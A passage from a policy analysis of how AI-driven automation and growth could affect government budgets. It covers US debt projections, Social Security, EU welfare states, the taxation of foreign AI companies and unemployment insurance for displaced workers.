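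History also supports ITIF's position. From the 1950s to 2023, the US labour share mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent and fell by an average of only 0.1 percent a year, even as computers and the internet spread. A five-point fall in one year would cover most of that range. Anyone who forecasts such a fall needs to explain why AI would break a pattern that earlier technologies did not. The best available explanation is still that AI may be able to do the new tasks too. In 2023, before most companies used AI, the labour share was already at the bottom of its usual range.

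If AI displaced 10 percent of workers over ten years, and none of them found other work, the labour share would fall by about 5.7 points, all else equal. That is more than half a point a year, several times the historical pace, but ITIF's test would show no loss of revenue in any year.

A fixed dollar amount is the wrong comparison for most of the budget, because spending grows too (see the first section). Dynan and colleagues note that federal revenue has shown no trend relative to GDP over the past six decades, and nor has spending on benefits outside Social Security and the major health programmes, or the non-defence spending that Congress sets each year. In practice, politicians have let revenue and much of spending grow with the economy. ITIF's fixed-dollar comparison does suit interest and repayments on existing debt, most of which don't rise just because the economy grows.

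In a $30 trillion economy, a five-point fall in the labour share would leave annual revenue about $75 billion lower than otherwise at average tax rates, or about $165 billion lower if the lost pay had belonged to households in the top fifth. Normal growth adds about $210 billion to federal revenue each year, so total revenue would still rise and neither loss would show up in ITIF's test. If competition pushed the price of AI services so low that there was no extra profit to tax, the loss would be about $300 billion, and revenue would fall even by ITIF's measure. The price of AI services could therefore affect revenue more than the exact size of the fall in the labour share.

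## Whether faster growth repairs the US federal budget

The tax losses in the previous section don't account for growth. If AI makes the economy much larger, the government could collect more tax in total even if it collected less from each dollar of income, and its existing debt could shrink relative to GDP. Elon Musk has said that AI and robotics are "pretty much the only thing" that will solve the US debt crisis (Pringle 2026, *Elon Musk says AI is the only way*).

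CBO projects that federal debt held by the public, now about $31 trillion, will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. The figure of more than $39 trillion in news reports also includes what the government owes to its own trust funds.

CBO already assumes in its projection that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) over the coming decade. That makes GDP about 1 percent larger by 2036, according to KfW (2026), a German state-owned bank. There is still little evidence for even this small gain. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI had done little to raise productivity across the economy by mid-2026, and they attribute the recent pickup to older causes.

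CBO must also assume that current law stays in place and that temporary tax cuts therefore expire. In *An Update on The Federal Budget Outlook*, Auerbach and Gale (2026) instead assume that Congress extends those cuts and maintains government services, and they project debt of 211 percent of GDP in 2056.

### How growth changes the debt ratio

The debt ratio, meaning debt as a share of GDP, depends on the interest rate the government pays, the growth of GDP and the primary deficit:

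next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) + primary deficit

Interest adds to the debt, and growth enlarges the economy that supports it. The next table starts from debt of 101 percent of GDP. Its first row roughly matches CBO's forecasts, with GDP growth of 3.8 percent a year including inflation, an average interest rate of 3.3 percent and a primary deficit of 2.5 percent of GDP.

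| Growth | Interest rate on all debt | Primary deficit | Debt ratio a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 103.0% |
| 4.8% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 102.1% |
| 4.8% | 4.3% | 2.5% | 103.0% |
| 4.8% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 102.0% |

An extra percentage point of economic growth lowers the ratio of debt to GDP by about a percentage point a year, but an equal rise in interest rates cancels the gain. CBO expects that when total factor productivity growth rises, interest rates will rise by roughly as much. The government pays the higher rate only on new borrowing and on old debt as it comes due, so faster growth helps for some years, until the average rate on the debt has risen by as much as growth has. After that, faster growth lowers the debt ratio only if it also reduces the primary deficit as a share of GDP.

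### Spending that fails to keep up

Dynan and colleagues model four scenarios on top of CBO's projection. In the mildest, AI adds another 0.5 percentage points a year to TFP growth in most private business, nobody loses work, and all incomes rise in proportion. GDP is about 5 percent higher than in CBO's projection after ten years and 16 percent higher after thirty. Debt in 2056 is 136 percent of GDP, 39 percentage points lower than CBO projects, which offsets about half of the projected increase.

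| Source of the reduction | Points of GDP by 2056 |
|---|---|
| Spending other than interest grows more slowly than GDP | 30 |
| Revenue grows slightly faster than GDP | 2 |
| Existing debt shrinks relative to GDP, after higher interest rates | 7 |
| Total | 39 |

Revenue contributes little because it grows mostly in line with GDP. Its share of GDP rises slightly because the law adjusts tax brackets for inflation but not for real growth, so taxpayers move into higher brackets as their real incomes rise. After three decades, this makes annual revenue higher by only 0.14 percent of GDP.

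Spending lags for several reasons. Social Security ties a new retiree's benefit to wages, but after that the benefit rises only with prices. If real wages grow half a percentage point faster each year, the benefit of someone who has been retired for 20 years is about 10 percent smaller, relative to current wages, than it would otherwise be. Faster growth also lifts some people out of poverty, so fewer qualify for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

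Other savings come from the way CBO makes its projections. When it tests faster growth, it leaves Medicare spending unchanged for the first ten years. Dynan and colleagues also assume that discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year for areas such as defence, transport and research, rises only with inflation for the first decade, then gradually returns to growing with GDP. This spending falls from 6.1 to 4.5 percent of GDP by 2056.

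Dynan and colleagues say the improvement may be "at least partly illusory", because politicians have usually let most of these programmes grow with the economy. If all non-interest spending kept up with GDP, the 39-point reduction would shrink to about 9 points, and debt would still reach 166 percent of GDP. The Social Security savings are more secure than the rest because they happen unless Congress changes the law, whereas the discretionary savings require Congress to hold back spending every year while the country gets richer. Although median personal income, after inflation, is more than 50 percent higher than it was half a century ago, voters still show little willingness to accept higher taxes or lower benefits.

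The gain is also about the same size as the 36-point difference between CBO's debt projection and Auerbach and Gale's. Congress could offset the debt reduction from three decades of moderately faster growth just by extending tax cuts and maintaining services.

The interest rate assumption matters less. If rates didn't rise at all, the reduction in debt would be 12 points larger. Rates could stay flat if foreign investors put more money into the United States. Heavy spending on data centres and power plants could instead push them up further.

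### Who loses work and who gains income

The other scenarios add inequality, job loss and a shift of income to capital. In the last row, a variant of the fourth scenario, high earners also share in the gains. Dynan and colleagues leave taxes and benefit rules unchanged in every scenario.

| Scenario | Added TFP growth, points a year | Job loss | Who receives the extra income | Cut in debt by 2056, points of GDP | Debt in 2056, % of GDP |
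|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 | None | Everyone, in proportion | 39 | 136 |
| 2. Inequality rises | 0.5 | None | Workers and owners in the richest fifth | 49 | 126 |
| 3. Jobs lost, new jobs emerge | 0.5 | Unemployment +1 point, participation −1 point | Workers and owners in the richest fifth | 49 | 126 |
| 4. Capital wins | 1.0 | Unemployment +2 points, participation −4 points | Owners in the richest fifth | 49 | 126 |
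| 4, with gains shared with labour | 1.0 | As above | Workers and owners in the richest fifth | 94 | 81 |

Debt falls more in the second scenario than in the first because all the extra income from AI goes to the richest fifth of households, who pay 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. By 2056 the extra income is about 14 percent of GDP, so the higher tax rate brings in an additional 0.7 percent of GDP a year. This helps the budget, but the other four-fifths of households gain no income from AI.

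Job loss does no harm to the budget in the third scenario because Dynan and colleagues assume that the people still in work make up for all of the lost labour, by working longer hours or becoming more skilled. This keeps GDP and the labour share the same as in the second scenario. Dynan and colleagues don't estimate the debt separately, and they leave out the extra benefits that people without work would claim. They acknowledge that debt would fall by less if the lost labour reduced GDP.

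By a rough calculation, these omissions could shrink the cut in debt by 2056 from 49 points of GDP to about 38, slightly less than in the scenario with no job loss or rise in inequality. With the corrected headcount from the second section, 4.2 million fewer people have work. If each receives $10,000 a year in federal benefits, the cost is about 0.14 percent of GDP a year. If they earned average pay and nobody makes up for their work, the government also loses about 0.3 percent of GDP a year in tax. These losses build up over ten years and then persist, adding about 11 points of GDP to the debt by 2056, before interest.

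In the fourth scenario, GDP is 35 percent higher after 30 years, yet debt falls by no more than in the second and third. All the extra income goes to owners, who pay about 15 percent tax on it, the rate derived in the previous section. In the variant, high-paid workers share the gains, the government collects 25.9 percent of the extra income, and debt falls below today's level. The higher tax rate lowers debt by a further 45 points of GDP, almost as much as the extra growth does at the lower rate.

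The 49-point reduction in the fourth scenario is also too large, because it leaves out the tax lost when existing wages turn into profit. That loss reaches about 0.5 percent of GDP a year once all the job losses have happened. Since they build up over 30 years, the lost tax totals 7 or 8 points of GDP. Benefits of $10,000 a year for each of the 13.5 million people without work would offset about 7 more points. That leaves a reduction of about 35 points, which is smaller than in the first scenario even though the fourth has twice the added TFP growth.

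### Five forces that reduce the gain

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) covers a shorter period, ending in 2036, and models more of the side effects. It also has four scenarios: a traditional productivity boom that benefits the whole economy, one that disrupts the labour market, one centred on health care, and a combination of all three.

Harris and colleagues say the traditional boom cuts the deficit by about 5 percent of GDP, but they also describe a fall from roughly 6 to 2 percent, which is only 4 points. The most likely explanation is that the two descriptions start from different years. The deficit was 5.8 percent of GDP in 2025, but CBO projects 6.7 percent, or $3.1 trillion, for 2036, according to CRFB's *CBO Releases February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). The boom lowers the 2036 deficit by $2.2 trillion, or 4.7 percent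 of the GDP that CBO projects for that year, which leaves $0.9 trillion, or about 2 percent. Analysts should therefore subtract the 5 points from the 2036 projection, not from the 2025 deficit.

Five effects specific to AI then offset more than half of the improvement. The figures below come from Bove (2026), *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*.

| Force | How it raises the deficit | Size |
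|---|---|---|
| Longer lives | More people draw Social Security and Medicare | 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036 |
| Fewer people in work | More people claim food assistance, disability and other benefits | 6 million fewer workers by 2036 |
| Income moves from wages to profits | The average tax rate falls | Not given |
| Higher interest rates | Debt costs more to service | About $60 billion by 2036 |
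| AI arms race | Defence spending rises | More than $350 billion over ten years |

The effects whose size is reported probably account for less than half of what the government gives back. If each additional retiree costs $40,000 a year and each person without work costs $20,000, these costs, plus interest and a tenth of the defence total, come to about $335 billion in 2036. The government gives back more than half of $2.2 trillion, or over $1.1 trillion. Most of the rest presumably comes from weaker tax revenue, as fewer people work and more income goes to owners.

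Pringle reports that the five forces cancel between half and two-thirds of the improvement. The deficit in 2036 would then be about 4.3 to 5.1 percent of GDP, which is far from a balanced budget but could nearly stop the debt ratio from rising. A country with debt of 120 percent of GDP, the level CBO projects for 2036, and growth of 3.8 percent can run a deficit of 4.4 percent of GDP without raising its debt ratio. Faster growth would allow a slightly larger deficit. The relief might not last, because the population will continue to age after 2036, when the estimates by Harris and colleagues end.

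The interest estimate looks low. CBO's projections imply debt of about $56 trillion in 2036, so an increase of only a tenth of a percentage point in the government's average interest rate would add about $60 billion in interest. Riedl (2026), in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*, assumes an increase of 0.4 points and gets $240 billion. CBO's own rule, under which rates rise about as much as TFP growth, would probably also give more than $60 billion for a boom of this size. By contrast, KfW cites a study by Kung and colleagues (2026) in which AI growth improves the government's finances and lowers interest rates, because bond investors rely on the government's future revenue.

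AI's effect on health care could also widen or narrow the deficit. *The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2025) simulates how AI might change death rates, the price of health care and demand for it. Depending on how those three change, spending on older people raises the annual deficit in 2044 by as much as 1.63 percent of GDP or lowers it by as much as 0.82 percent of GDP. AI could cut administrative costs, which are about a quarter of US health spending, but Riedl points out that providers and insurers have often kept past savings for themselves.

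A May 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argues that faster productivity growth would make the deficit worse, because a richer country's extra spending on health care and interest would exceed its extra tax revenue. This requires strong assumptions. At 2026 levels, a 10 percent larger economy would bring in about $560 billion more revenue. A full-point rise in interest rates on all federal debt would use up about $310 billion of that. Medicare and Medicaid, which together cost roughly $1.7 trillion a year, would have to grow by about 15 percent to use up the rest. Health costs have historically grown faster than GDP, so some of this is likely, but it is pessimistic to assume as a central case that they would grow one and a half times as fast as the economy while interest rates also rose by a full point.

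### What growth could bring by 2030 and 2036

Estimates that count only added revenue are much smaller than the headline result for the traditional boom. In their rapid scenario, Iselin and Nunn assume that GDP grows 3.3 percent a year while labour's share of income falls. They estimate that this would add $216 billion of revenue in 2030, which Axios compares with the $2.2 trillion deficit that CBO projects for that year. In their slow scenario, revenue hardly changes.

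Riedl assumes that AI raises productivity growth by 1 point a year, about as much as the technology boom that began in the late 1990s. Under that assumption, revenue is $143 billion higher in 2028 and $834 billion higher in 2036. After adding some smaller savings and subtracting $250 billion for displaced workers and $240 billion for interest, Riedl estimates a net gain of about $600 billion.

| Estimate | Year | Improvement | Projected deficit | Share of deficit removed |
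|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iselin and Nunn, rapid growth, revenue only | 2030 | $0.2 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 10% |
| Riedl, after offsets | 2036 | $0.6 trillion | $4.4 trillion | 14% |
| Harris and colleagues, traditional boom | 2036 | $2.2 trillion | $3.1 trillion | 71% |
| Harris and colleagues, after offsets | 2036 | $0.7–1.1 trillion | $3.1 trillion | 24–35% |

The estimates differ partly because they start from different deficits. Riedl's projection of $4.4 trillion is based on Congress continuing current policies, including tax cuts due to expire. The same $600 billion would remove 19 percent of the $3.1 trillion deficit that CBO projects.

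The size of the boom probably explains more. The government collects about 18 cents of revenue per dollar of GDP, so if spending stayed the same, an improvement of $2.2 trillion would take about $12 trillion of additional GDP. GDP would then be a quarter larger than CBO projects for 2036. The required growth would be smaller if AI also made government programmes cheaper, or if a stock market boom raised capital gains tax revenue, as in the 1990s, though the gains from that boom disappeared within a decade. Harris and colleagues find that the growth rate affects the deficit far more than any other variable, so their traditional boom is best read as an optimistic case.

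Dario Amodei has suggested that growth may be so high that the budget balances by itself. Riedl calculates that this would require labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 5.5 percent a year and stay there. AI capable of that would probably also displace many more workers and attract enormous investment, so the cost of benefits and interest would rise along with revenue. Results that account for offsets such as these are the better guide for a forecast to 2036. AI-driven growth could plausibly remove a seventh to a third of the deficit, and the lower end is the safer estimate if most of the gains go to owners.

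### Social Security and Medicare

The trust funds for Social Security and for Medicare's hospital care rely mainly on payroll tax, so job loss could weaken them even while growth improves the rest of the budget. Bove reports that, without reform, the Social Security funds will run out in 2032 and the Medicare fund a year later. Once a fund is empty, it can legally pay out only what it takes in, so benefits would fall unless Congress acted. CBO's debt projections assume that the government will borrow to keep paying full benefits.

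When AI replaces a worker, the general budget can gain revenue while the trust funds lose it. The $100,000 worker from the previous section generates about $14,200 in payroll tax for the trust funds and $11,600 in income tax for the general budget. If her pay becomes profit taxed at 15 percent, the general budget collects $15,000, which is $3,400 more than before, but the trust funds lose the full $14,200.

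Social Security's funds also depend less on high earners than the general budget does. The Social Security tax is 12.4 percent of wages up to $184,500 in 2026, split between employer and employee. A wage of $100,000 brings in $12,400, and a wage of $400,000 brings in about $22,900. Per $100 of pay, Social Security therefore loses more than twice as much when AI replaces the lower-paid worker. Income tax takes a larger share of higher wages, so a forecast of job losses among professionals can imply severe losses for the general budget and fairly mild ones for Social Security.

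If AI raises everyone's wages, payroll tax revenue rises immediately, while the benefits of people who have already retired rise only with prices, so the trust funds last longer. In the fourth scenario of Dynan and colleagues, all the extra income goes to owners and yields no payroll tax. About 8 percent fewer people work. If those people would have earned average pay, the funds would lose about 8 percent of their payroll tax, or roughly $150 billion a year at 2026 levels. Total federal debt still falls relative to GDP in this scenario. People with long gaps in their work records would later qualify for smaller pensions, but that saving comes decades after the tax is lost.

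Most of those job losses would come after 2032, too late to affect when the funds run out. But if a recession put 5 percent of workers out of work within the next two years, payroll tax would be about $90 billion a year lower while they remained unemployed, and Congress would have less time to choose between raising payroll taxes, cutting benefits and paying pensions out of other revenue.

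## Welfare states, and countries that buy their AI from abroad

In the US projections, faster growth lowers the debt ratio mainly because spending grows more slowly than the economy. European governments may find that hard to repeat, because they pay for most health care and education out of taxes, and people tend to want more of both as they get richer. Many European countries also buy their AI from American companies, so part of the profit that replaces wages may go to owners those countries can't tax.

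### Baumol's cost disease

When wages rise across the economy, services that still need people become more expensive relative to everything else. Economists call this the cost disease, after a 1967 article by William Baumol. Suppose a nurse earns €40,000 a year and treats 400 patients, so each patient costs €100 in pay. AI then makes private companies more productive, and they raise pay by 10 percent as they compete for workers. The hospital has to match the rise to keep its nurse, so each patient costs €110 for the same treatment. If AI also takes over some of her paperwork and she can treat 420 patients, the cost is about €105.

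Public services are more exposed to rising wages than the rest of the economy because they use more labour. In the European Union, pay makes up 78 percent of value added in public services and 46 percent elsewhere. But the cost disease appears only if wages rise. If AI puts so many people out of work that pay falls, public services become cheaper to provide, although the government also collects less tax on pay.

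### More output and a larger deficit

Bastani and colleagues built their model to measure this effect alongside the loss of tax revenue from wages. They apply the task model from the third section to a market sector and a public-service sector, which covers public administration, defence, education, health and social work. In the model, companies can rent as much capital as they want at a fixed world price.

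The model starts from 2023 data for the EU's 27 member states, where capital does 54 percent of tasks in the market sector and 22 percent in public services. In the benchmark scenario, those shares rise by 5 and 2.5 percentage points, respectively. Using capital for a task initially cuts the cost of that task by 20 percent. The labour share falls by about 4.5 percentage points, nearly as much as the global corporate labour share fell between 1975 and 2012.

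If the government expands public services as fast as a richer population wants, output grows by 12 percent, but the deficit still rises by 0.87 points of value added. The next table reconstructs the calculation from the model's tax and growth rates. It measures everything in market goods, so growth comes out slightly higher. The figures may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| | Before | After | Growth |
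|---|---|---|---|
| Value added | 100 | 112.6 | 12.6% |
| Labour tax (37.0%) | 19.2 | 19.7 | 2.8% |
| Capital tax (19.6%) | 9.4 | 11.6 | 23% |
| Consumption tax (19.6%) | 16.0 | 18.0 | 12.5% |
| All three taxes | 44.6 | 49.4 | 10.6% |
| Public services | 18.3 | 20.7 | 13.1% |

The government collects more money, but revenue grows more slowly than the economy because most of the new income goes to capital, which is taxed less than labour. The 4.5-point fall in the labour share, multiplied by the 17.4-point gap between the tax rates on labour and capital, accounts for 0.79 points of the increase in the deficit. The cost disease adds only 0.09 points, since wages rise by 2.8 percent and the cost of providing a given service by 1.5 percent. That could be too low, because in the model demand for public services rises in proportion to income, while health spending in the United States has grown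 faster than income.

If the government freezes public services in real terms, with the same number of school places and hospital treatments, the result reverses and the deficit falls by 1.54 points. The government saves 2.45 points because services shrink relative to the economy, and loses 0.91 points from the weaker tax base. But private consumption grows by 17 percent, and voters seem unlikely to accept no improvement in hospitals while their own spending rises that much. Letting services grow by 7.3 percent, instead of the 11.3 percent people would want, leaves the deficit unchanged. The IMF similarly says in its April 2026 *Fiscal Monitor* that AI growth can improve public finances if spending rises more slowly than revenue.

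The 0.87-point increase is about two-thirds of what the European Commission expects population ageing to add to EU public spending between 2022 and 2070. It would come on top of that cost.

If governments provide more services as demand rises, automating those services faster doesn't stop the deficit from growing. In the model, it rises by 0.83 points with no public-sector automation and by 0.92 points if public services automate as fast as the market sector. The extra automation makes services cheaper, but it also makes the country richer, so people want more services, and all the extra income goes to lightly taxed capital. AI that helps teachers and doctors do more, rather than replacing them, lowers the deficit in the model because it makes services cheaper without moving income away from labour.

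### Why the effect differs between countries

Bastani and colleagues apply the same benchmark scenario to every member state. Each country's result, in percentage points of value added, depends mainly on how much more heavily it taxes labour than capital.

| | Gap between labour and capital tax rates, points | Change in deficit if services follow demand | Change in deficit if services are frozen |
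|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 29.1 | +1.43 | −0.98 |
| Greece | 27.7 | +1.38 | −1.77 |
| Italy | 24.3 | +1.20 | −1.28 |
| Germany | 17.5 | +0.86 | −1.30 |
| France | 11.6 | +0.59 | −1.93 |
| Netherlands | 7.1 | +0.42 | −2.53 |
| Luxembourg | 7.3 | +0.41 | −2.02 |
| EU-27 | 17.4 | +0.87 | −1.54 |

The size of the welfare state matters much less. France has one of the largest public-service sectors in the EU but one of the smaller increases, because it taxes capital at 27 percent. Part of that rate comes from property and wealth taxes, and revenue from these may not grow with AI profits.

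Greece's rank depends on how self-employment income is classified. The main calculation treats all of it as capital income, and Greece has many self-employed people who pay little tax. If two-thirds of that income is counted as wages, Greece drops from second place to twenty-third. A finance ministry in a country with many small businesses should test both versions before relying on either.

### Benefits, jobs and capital

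Cash benefits, including pensions, cost 17.6 percent of value added in the EU, and the benchmark scenario holds that share steady. The share would fall by about 2.0 percentage points if benefits rose only with prices, and by about 1.5 points if they rose with wages. Either saving is larger than the 0.87-point increase in the deficit, so the overall budget would improve, but pensioners and other claimants would get a smaller share of a richer economy.

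The model assumes full employment, but job losses could cancel these savings. By a rough calculation, the improvement from tying benefits to wages would disappear if about 2 percent of workers lost their jobs and drew half their former pay in benefits, while their employers kept their former wages as profit. Dynan and colleagues project roughly that much job loss in their milder US scenario.

The results also depend on how much new capital arrives. If none does, displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks, wages fall by more than 9 percent, and output grows by only 0.6 percent. The deficit rises by 0.47 points if services follow demand and falls by 0.34 points if they don't grow. Bastani and colleagues suggest reading this version as the short run and the benchmark as the long run.

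Windfall Trust gets much larger losses from a simulation of an average OECD country. Across six scenarios, total tax revenue over ten years ranges from roughly flat to 15 percent lower, and including support for displaced workers raises the loss to as much as 28 percent. In a country that collects a third of GDP in tax, a 15 percent loss is about 5 percent of GDP, or roughly six times the increase in the EU benchmark. The two estimates are compatible, because Windfall Trust tests how bad the effect could be under harsher assumptions and doesn't present its scenarios as forecasts. It also stresses the risk that the profits go to companies based abroad, which the EU benchmark leaves out.

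### When the owner lives abroad

A country can tax a domestic owner twice, once when she earns a profit and again when she spends it. A foreign owner spends most of the money elsewhere, so the country loses most of the consumption tax. It also loses the capital tax if only the owner's home country taxes the profit. The next table applies the model's average EU tax rates to €100, assuming people spend everything left after tax.

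| Who receives the €100 | Tax on income | Tax on spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker | €37 | €10 | €47 |
| A domestic owner | €20 | €13 | €33 |
| A foreign owner who pays tax where the capital operates | €20 | €0 | €20 |
| A foreign owner who pays tax only at home | €0 | €0 | €0 |

Bastani and colleagues test a case in which foreign investors own all the capital that automation adds, about a fifth of the total. If those investors pay tax only at home, the EU deficit rises by 2.9 points of value added, whether public services follow demand or the government freezes them. The choice between them no longer matters because residents gain only through wages, which rise by 2.8 percent, so their demand for public services hardly grows. If the investors pay tax where the capital operates, the deficit rises by 0.8 points when services follow demand and by 0.2 points when the government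 freezes them.

The estimated 2.9-point increase in the deficit is probably too high for most countries, because it assumes that cash benefits keep up with value added, which grows far faster than residents' incomes. If benefits rose with wages instead, they would fall by almost 2 points as a share of value added, and the deficit would rise by a little over 1 point. Even so, the tax rules for foreign owners affect the result more than the cost disease or the pace of automation in hospitals and schools.

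### Which taxes reach a foreign AI company

Taxing capital where it operates is fairly simple for robots and data centres, but much harder for an AI model that a company licenses from abroad. Suppose a British insurer makes £100 million in profit before AI costs and pays an American company a £60 million licence fee. The fee is a business cost, so the insurer owes corporate tax on only £40 million, and the other £60 million becomes the American company's revenue.

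*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country that buys its AI from abroad and compares how much different taxes would collect. In the model, the foreign company charges far more for its AI than the AI costs to run, and this excess, or rent, equals about 13 percent of the country's output. For the UK, that would be more than a third of current tax revenue. Wossnig assumes the size of the rent and notes that the leading AI companies were still making losses, so the results are better evidence of how the taxes compare than of how much they would raise.

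| Tax | Revenue, % of output | Foreign share of the capital stock |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporate tax only | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax on the licence fee | 4.0 | 40% |

The robot tax is hard to avoid, but it misses the licence fee, where most of the lasting profit is. The levy taxes that profit because it applies to AI sales in the country, regardless of what the seller deducts. Under a withholding tax, the customer holds back part of each licence fee and pays it to the tax authority. In the model, the government gives this money to residents.

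Real taxes would raise less, because the rates in the table are high. Tax treaties often cap withholding taxes at between a few percent and about 15 percent. At 10 percent, the withholding tax would raise about 1.3 percent of output. The UK's digital services tax is 2 percent, and a levy at that rate would raise about 0.7 percent of output in the model.

The AI company can avoid either tax by recording its sales in a low-tax country, but not by moving its servers abroad. When Wossnig assumes the company can shift its sales more easily, revenue from the combined taxes falls from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output. The company might also offer less AI in a country that taxes it heavily. In a version of the model where it does, output falls to about four-fifths of its untaxed level, though revenue still rises with the tax rate. This loss depends on an assumed response, but it is large enough that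 a government should weigh it against the revenue in the table.

The ownership column shows what happens if the foreign company uses its profits to buy local assets. Without a tax on the rent, it ends up owning about 70 percent of the capital stock, which is an extreme case. If it instead takes all its profits out of the country as goods, it acquires no local capital, and output ends up about 30 percent lower because less is invested at home.

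Cheap AI is better than expensive AI for the budget of a country that imports it and can't tax the licence fee. Competition that pushes prices down to cost removes profits that the US government could tax, but an importing country collects little from those profits anyway. If competition cuts a €100 licence fee to €40, the other €60 stays in the country, and customers who spend it pay about €10 in consumption tax. Freely available models could have the same effect.

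### Developing countries

AI threatens a smaller share of jobs in poorer countries, but these countries also stand to gain less from it. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation by generative AI, less than a third of the rate in high-income countries. Losses may be above average in countries that sell call-centre work or programming abroad.

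*The Global Impact of AI*, a 2025 IMF study by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, estimates that AI could add more than twice as much growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better access to AI and better preparation would narrow the gap but probably not close it. Gains also differ widely among richer countries. *AI meets trade*, an OECD study by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person in OECD and G20 economies over the next decade. After ten years, incomes would be 1 percent higher than without AI in the country that gains least and about 10 percent higher in the one that gains most.

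Poorer governments also have less revenue to absorb a shock. In 2023, government revenue was 26 percent of GDP in emerging and developing economies and 45 percent in the EU, according to IMF slides by Aslett (2025). Tax avoidance already hurts poorer countries more. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai 2026) reports an estimate that lower-income countries lose $47 billion a year to tax abuse by multinationals and wealthy people. That equals 49 percent of their public health budgets, while rich countries' losses equal 9 percent of theirs.

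In *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) summarise an IMF exercise that explored five years of rapid AI progress. They warn that revenue from labour taxes could fall as the need for social spending rises, and call for countries to coordinate on taxation. A small country acting alone has little power to tax a foreign AI company, because the company can record its sales elsewhere or its home government can retaliate.

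### International tax agreements

Traditional rules let a country tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a presence there, such as an office or a factory. In 2021, more than 135 countries agreed to a two-part reform led by the OECD. The first part would let countries tax some of the profits that the largest multinationals earn from local customers, and the second sets a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent. The first part would do more for countries that import AI, but it has stalled. In October 2026, participating countries asked the OECD for a plan for further work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

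The minimum tax is already raising money. Ireland expects €5 billion from it next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). But Ireland benefits because multinationals record so much profit there, so its gain is a poor guide to what a country with many AI customers and few AI companies would collect. The agreement is also weakening. The United States has secured exemptions, and Brazil wants similar ones, according to International Tax Review's *A taxing week*.

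Several countries have introduced their own digital taxes, and the United States has threatened tariffs in response. According to Wossnig, the United States approved 25 percent tariffs over such taxes between 2019 and 2021, then suspended them. Canada later repealed its digital tax, and India dropped a similar levy. A government that relies on an AI levy should therefore subtract the possible cost of tariffs on its exports from the revenue it expects.

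The United Nations is negotiating a separate tax convention, with a protocol on cross-border services, including digital ones. African countries led the push for the convention. Negotiators are meeting in Nairobi until December 10, 2026, and plan to send final texts to the General Assembly in September 2027. Bajpai reports that only eight countries voted against the terms of the negotiations, including the United States, Japan and the UK, although the UK could gain from stronger rights to tax foreign AI companies.

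Some countries want the UN tax convention to require members to renegotiate their existing tax treaties, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*. Renegotiation could raise the caps on withholding taxes, which would let importing countries collect more from AI licence fees. But the United States has said it will reject the convention, so the caps in its treaties, which cover many of the companies that sell the most advanced AI, would probably stay.

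## What it costs to support people who lose their jobs

The cost of supporting people who lose their jobs depends mostly on how long they need help. Someone who finds a similar job within six months may cost the government $13,000, while someone who never finds one may need support for decades. Unemployment insurance, wage insurance and training suit people who can find a similar job quickly. Public jobs, shorter working weeks and a universal basic income (UBI) suit an economy in which many people never do.

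### Unemployment insurance

A laid-off American generally gets about half her former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. If she earned $1,000 a week, she gets $500, or $13,000 over the full period. If she earned $2,000 a week and her state caps the benefit at $600, she gets 30 percent of her old pay. States set the caps and time limits and raise most of the money through payroll taxes.

Dynan and colleagues see two advantages in using unemployment insurance to support people who lose their jobs to AI. The programme already exists, so a government can expand it faster than it could build a new one. It also pays regardless of why the job disappeared, so nobody has to prove that AI was responsible. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* similarly argues for repairing ordinary unemployment insurance, across all industries, before trying anything new.

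The unemployment insurance system failed badly under pressure in 2020. NELP, a group that campaigns for workers' rights, reports in *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) that weekly claims jumped from 211,000 to 6.6 million, nearly ten times the previous record of 695,000, set in 1982. AI is unlikely to produce a jump like that. If it displaced 10 percent of workers, or 17 million people, evenly over ten years, it would add about 33,000 claims a week to the current level of roughly 211,000. Even if all 17 million lost their jobs within a year, weekly claims would average about 540,000, below the 1982 record.

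The six-month limit on benefits is a bigger problem. If 18 percent of unemployed people find work each month, as in the slower case in the third section, about 30 percent are still out of work when their benefits stop. A bookkeeper who has to learn a new occupation could easily be one of them.

A bill that Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats introduced in October would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5 percent (Blake 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Gradual displacement might never trigger that extension. In the slower case, unemployment reaches only 5.7 percent, and it would reach 8.5 percent only if the share of unemployed people finding work each month fell to about 12 percent. The trigger would be even harder to reach if many people gave up looking for work. A trigger based on how long people stay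 out of work would suit job loss from AI better.

The bill's Transition Wages programme would help more of these people by giving up to 26 extra weeks of support to workers who retrain after technology displaces them. But the bill is unlikely to pass, because Democrats lack a Senate majority. The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centre-left think tank, also calls for automatic extensions, along with a national minimum standard for benefits.

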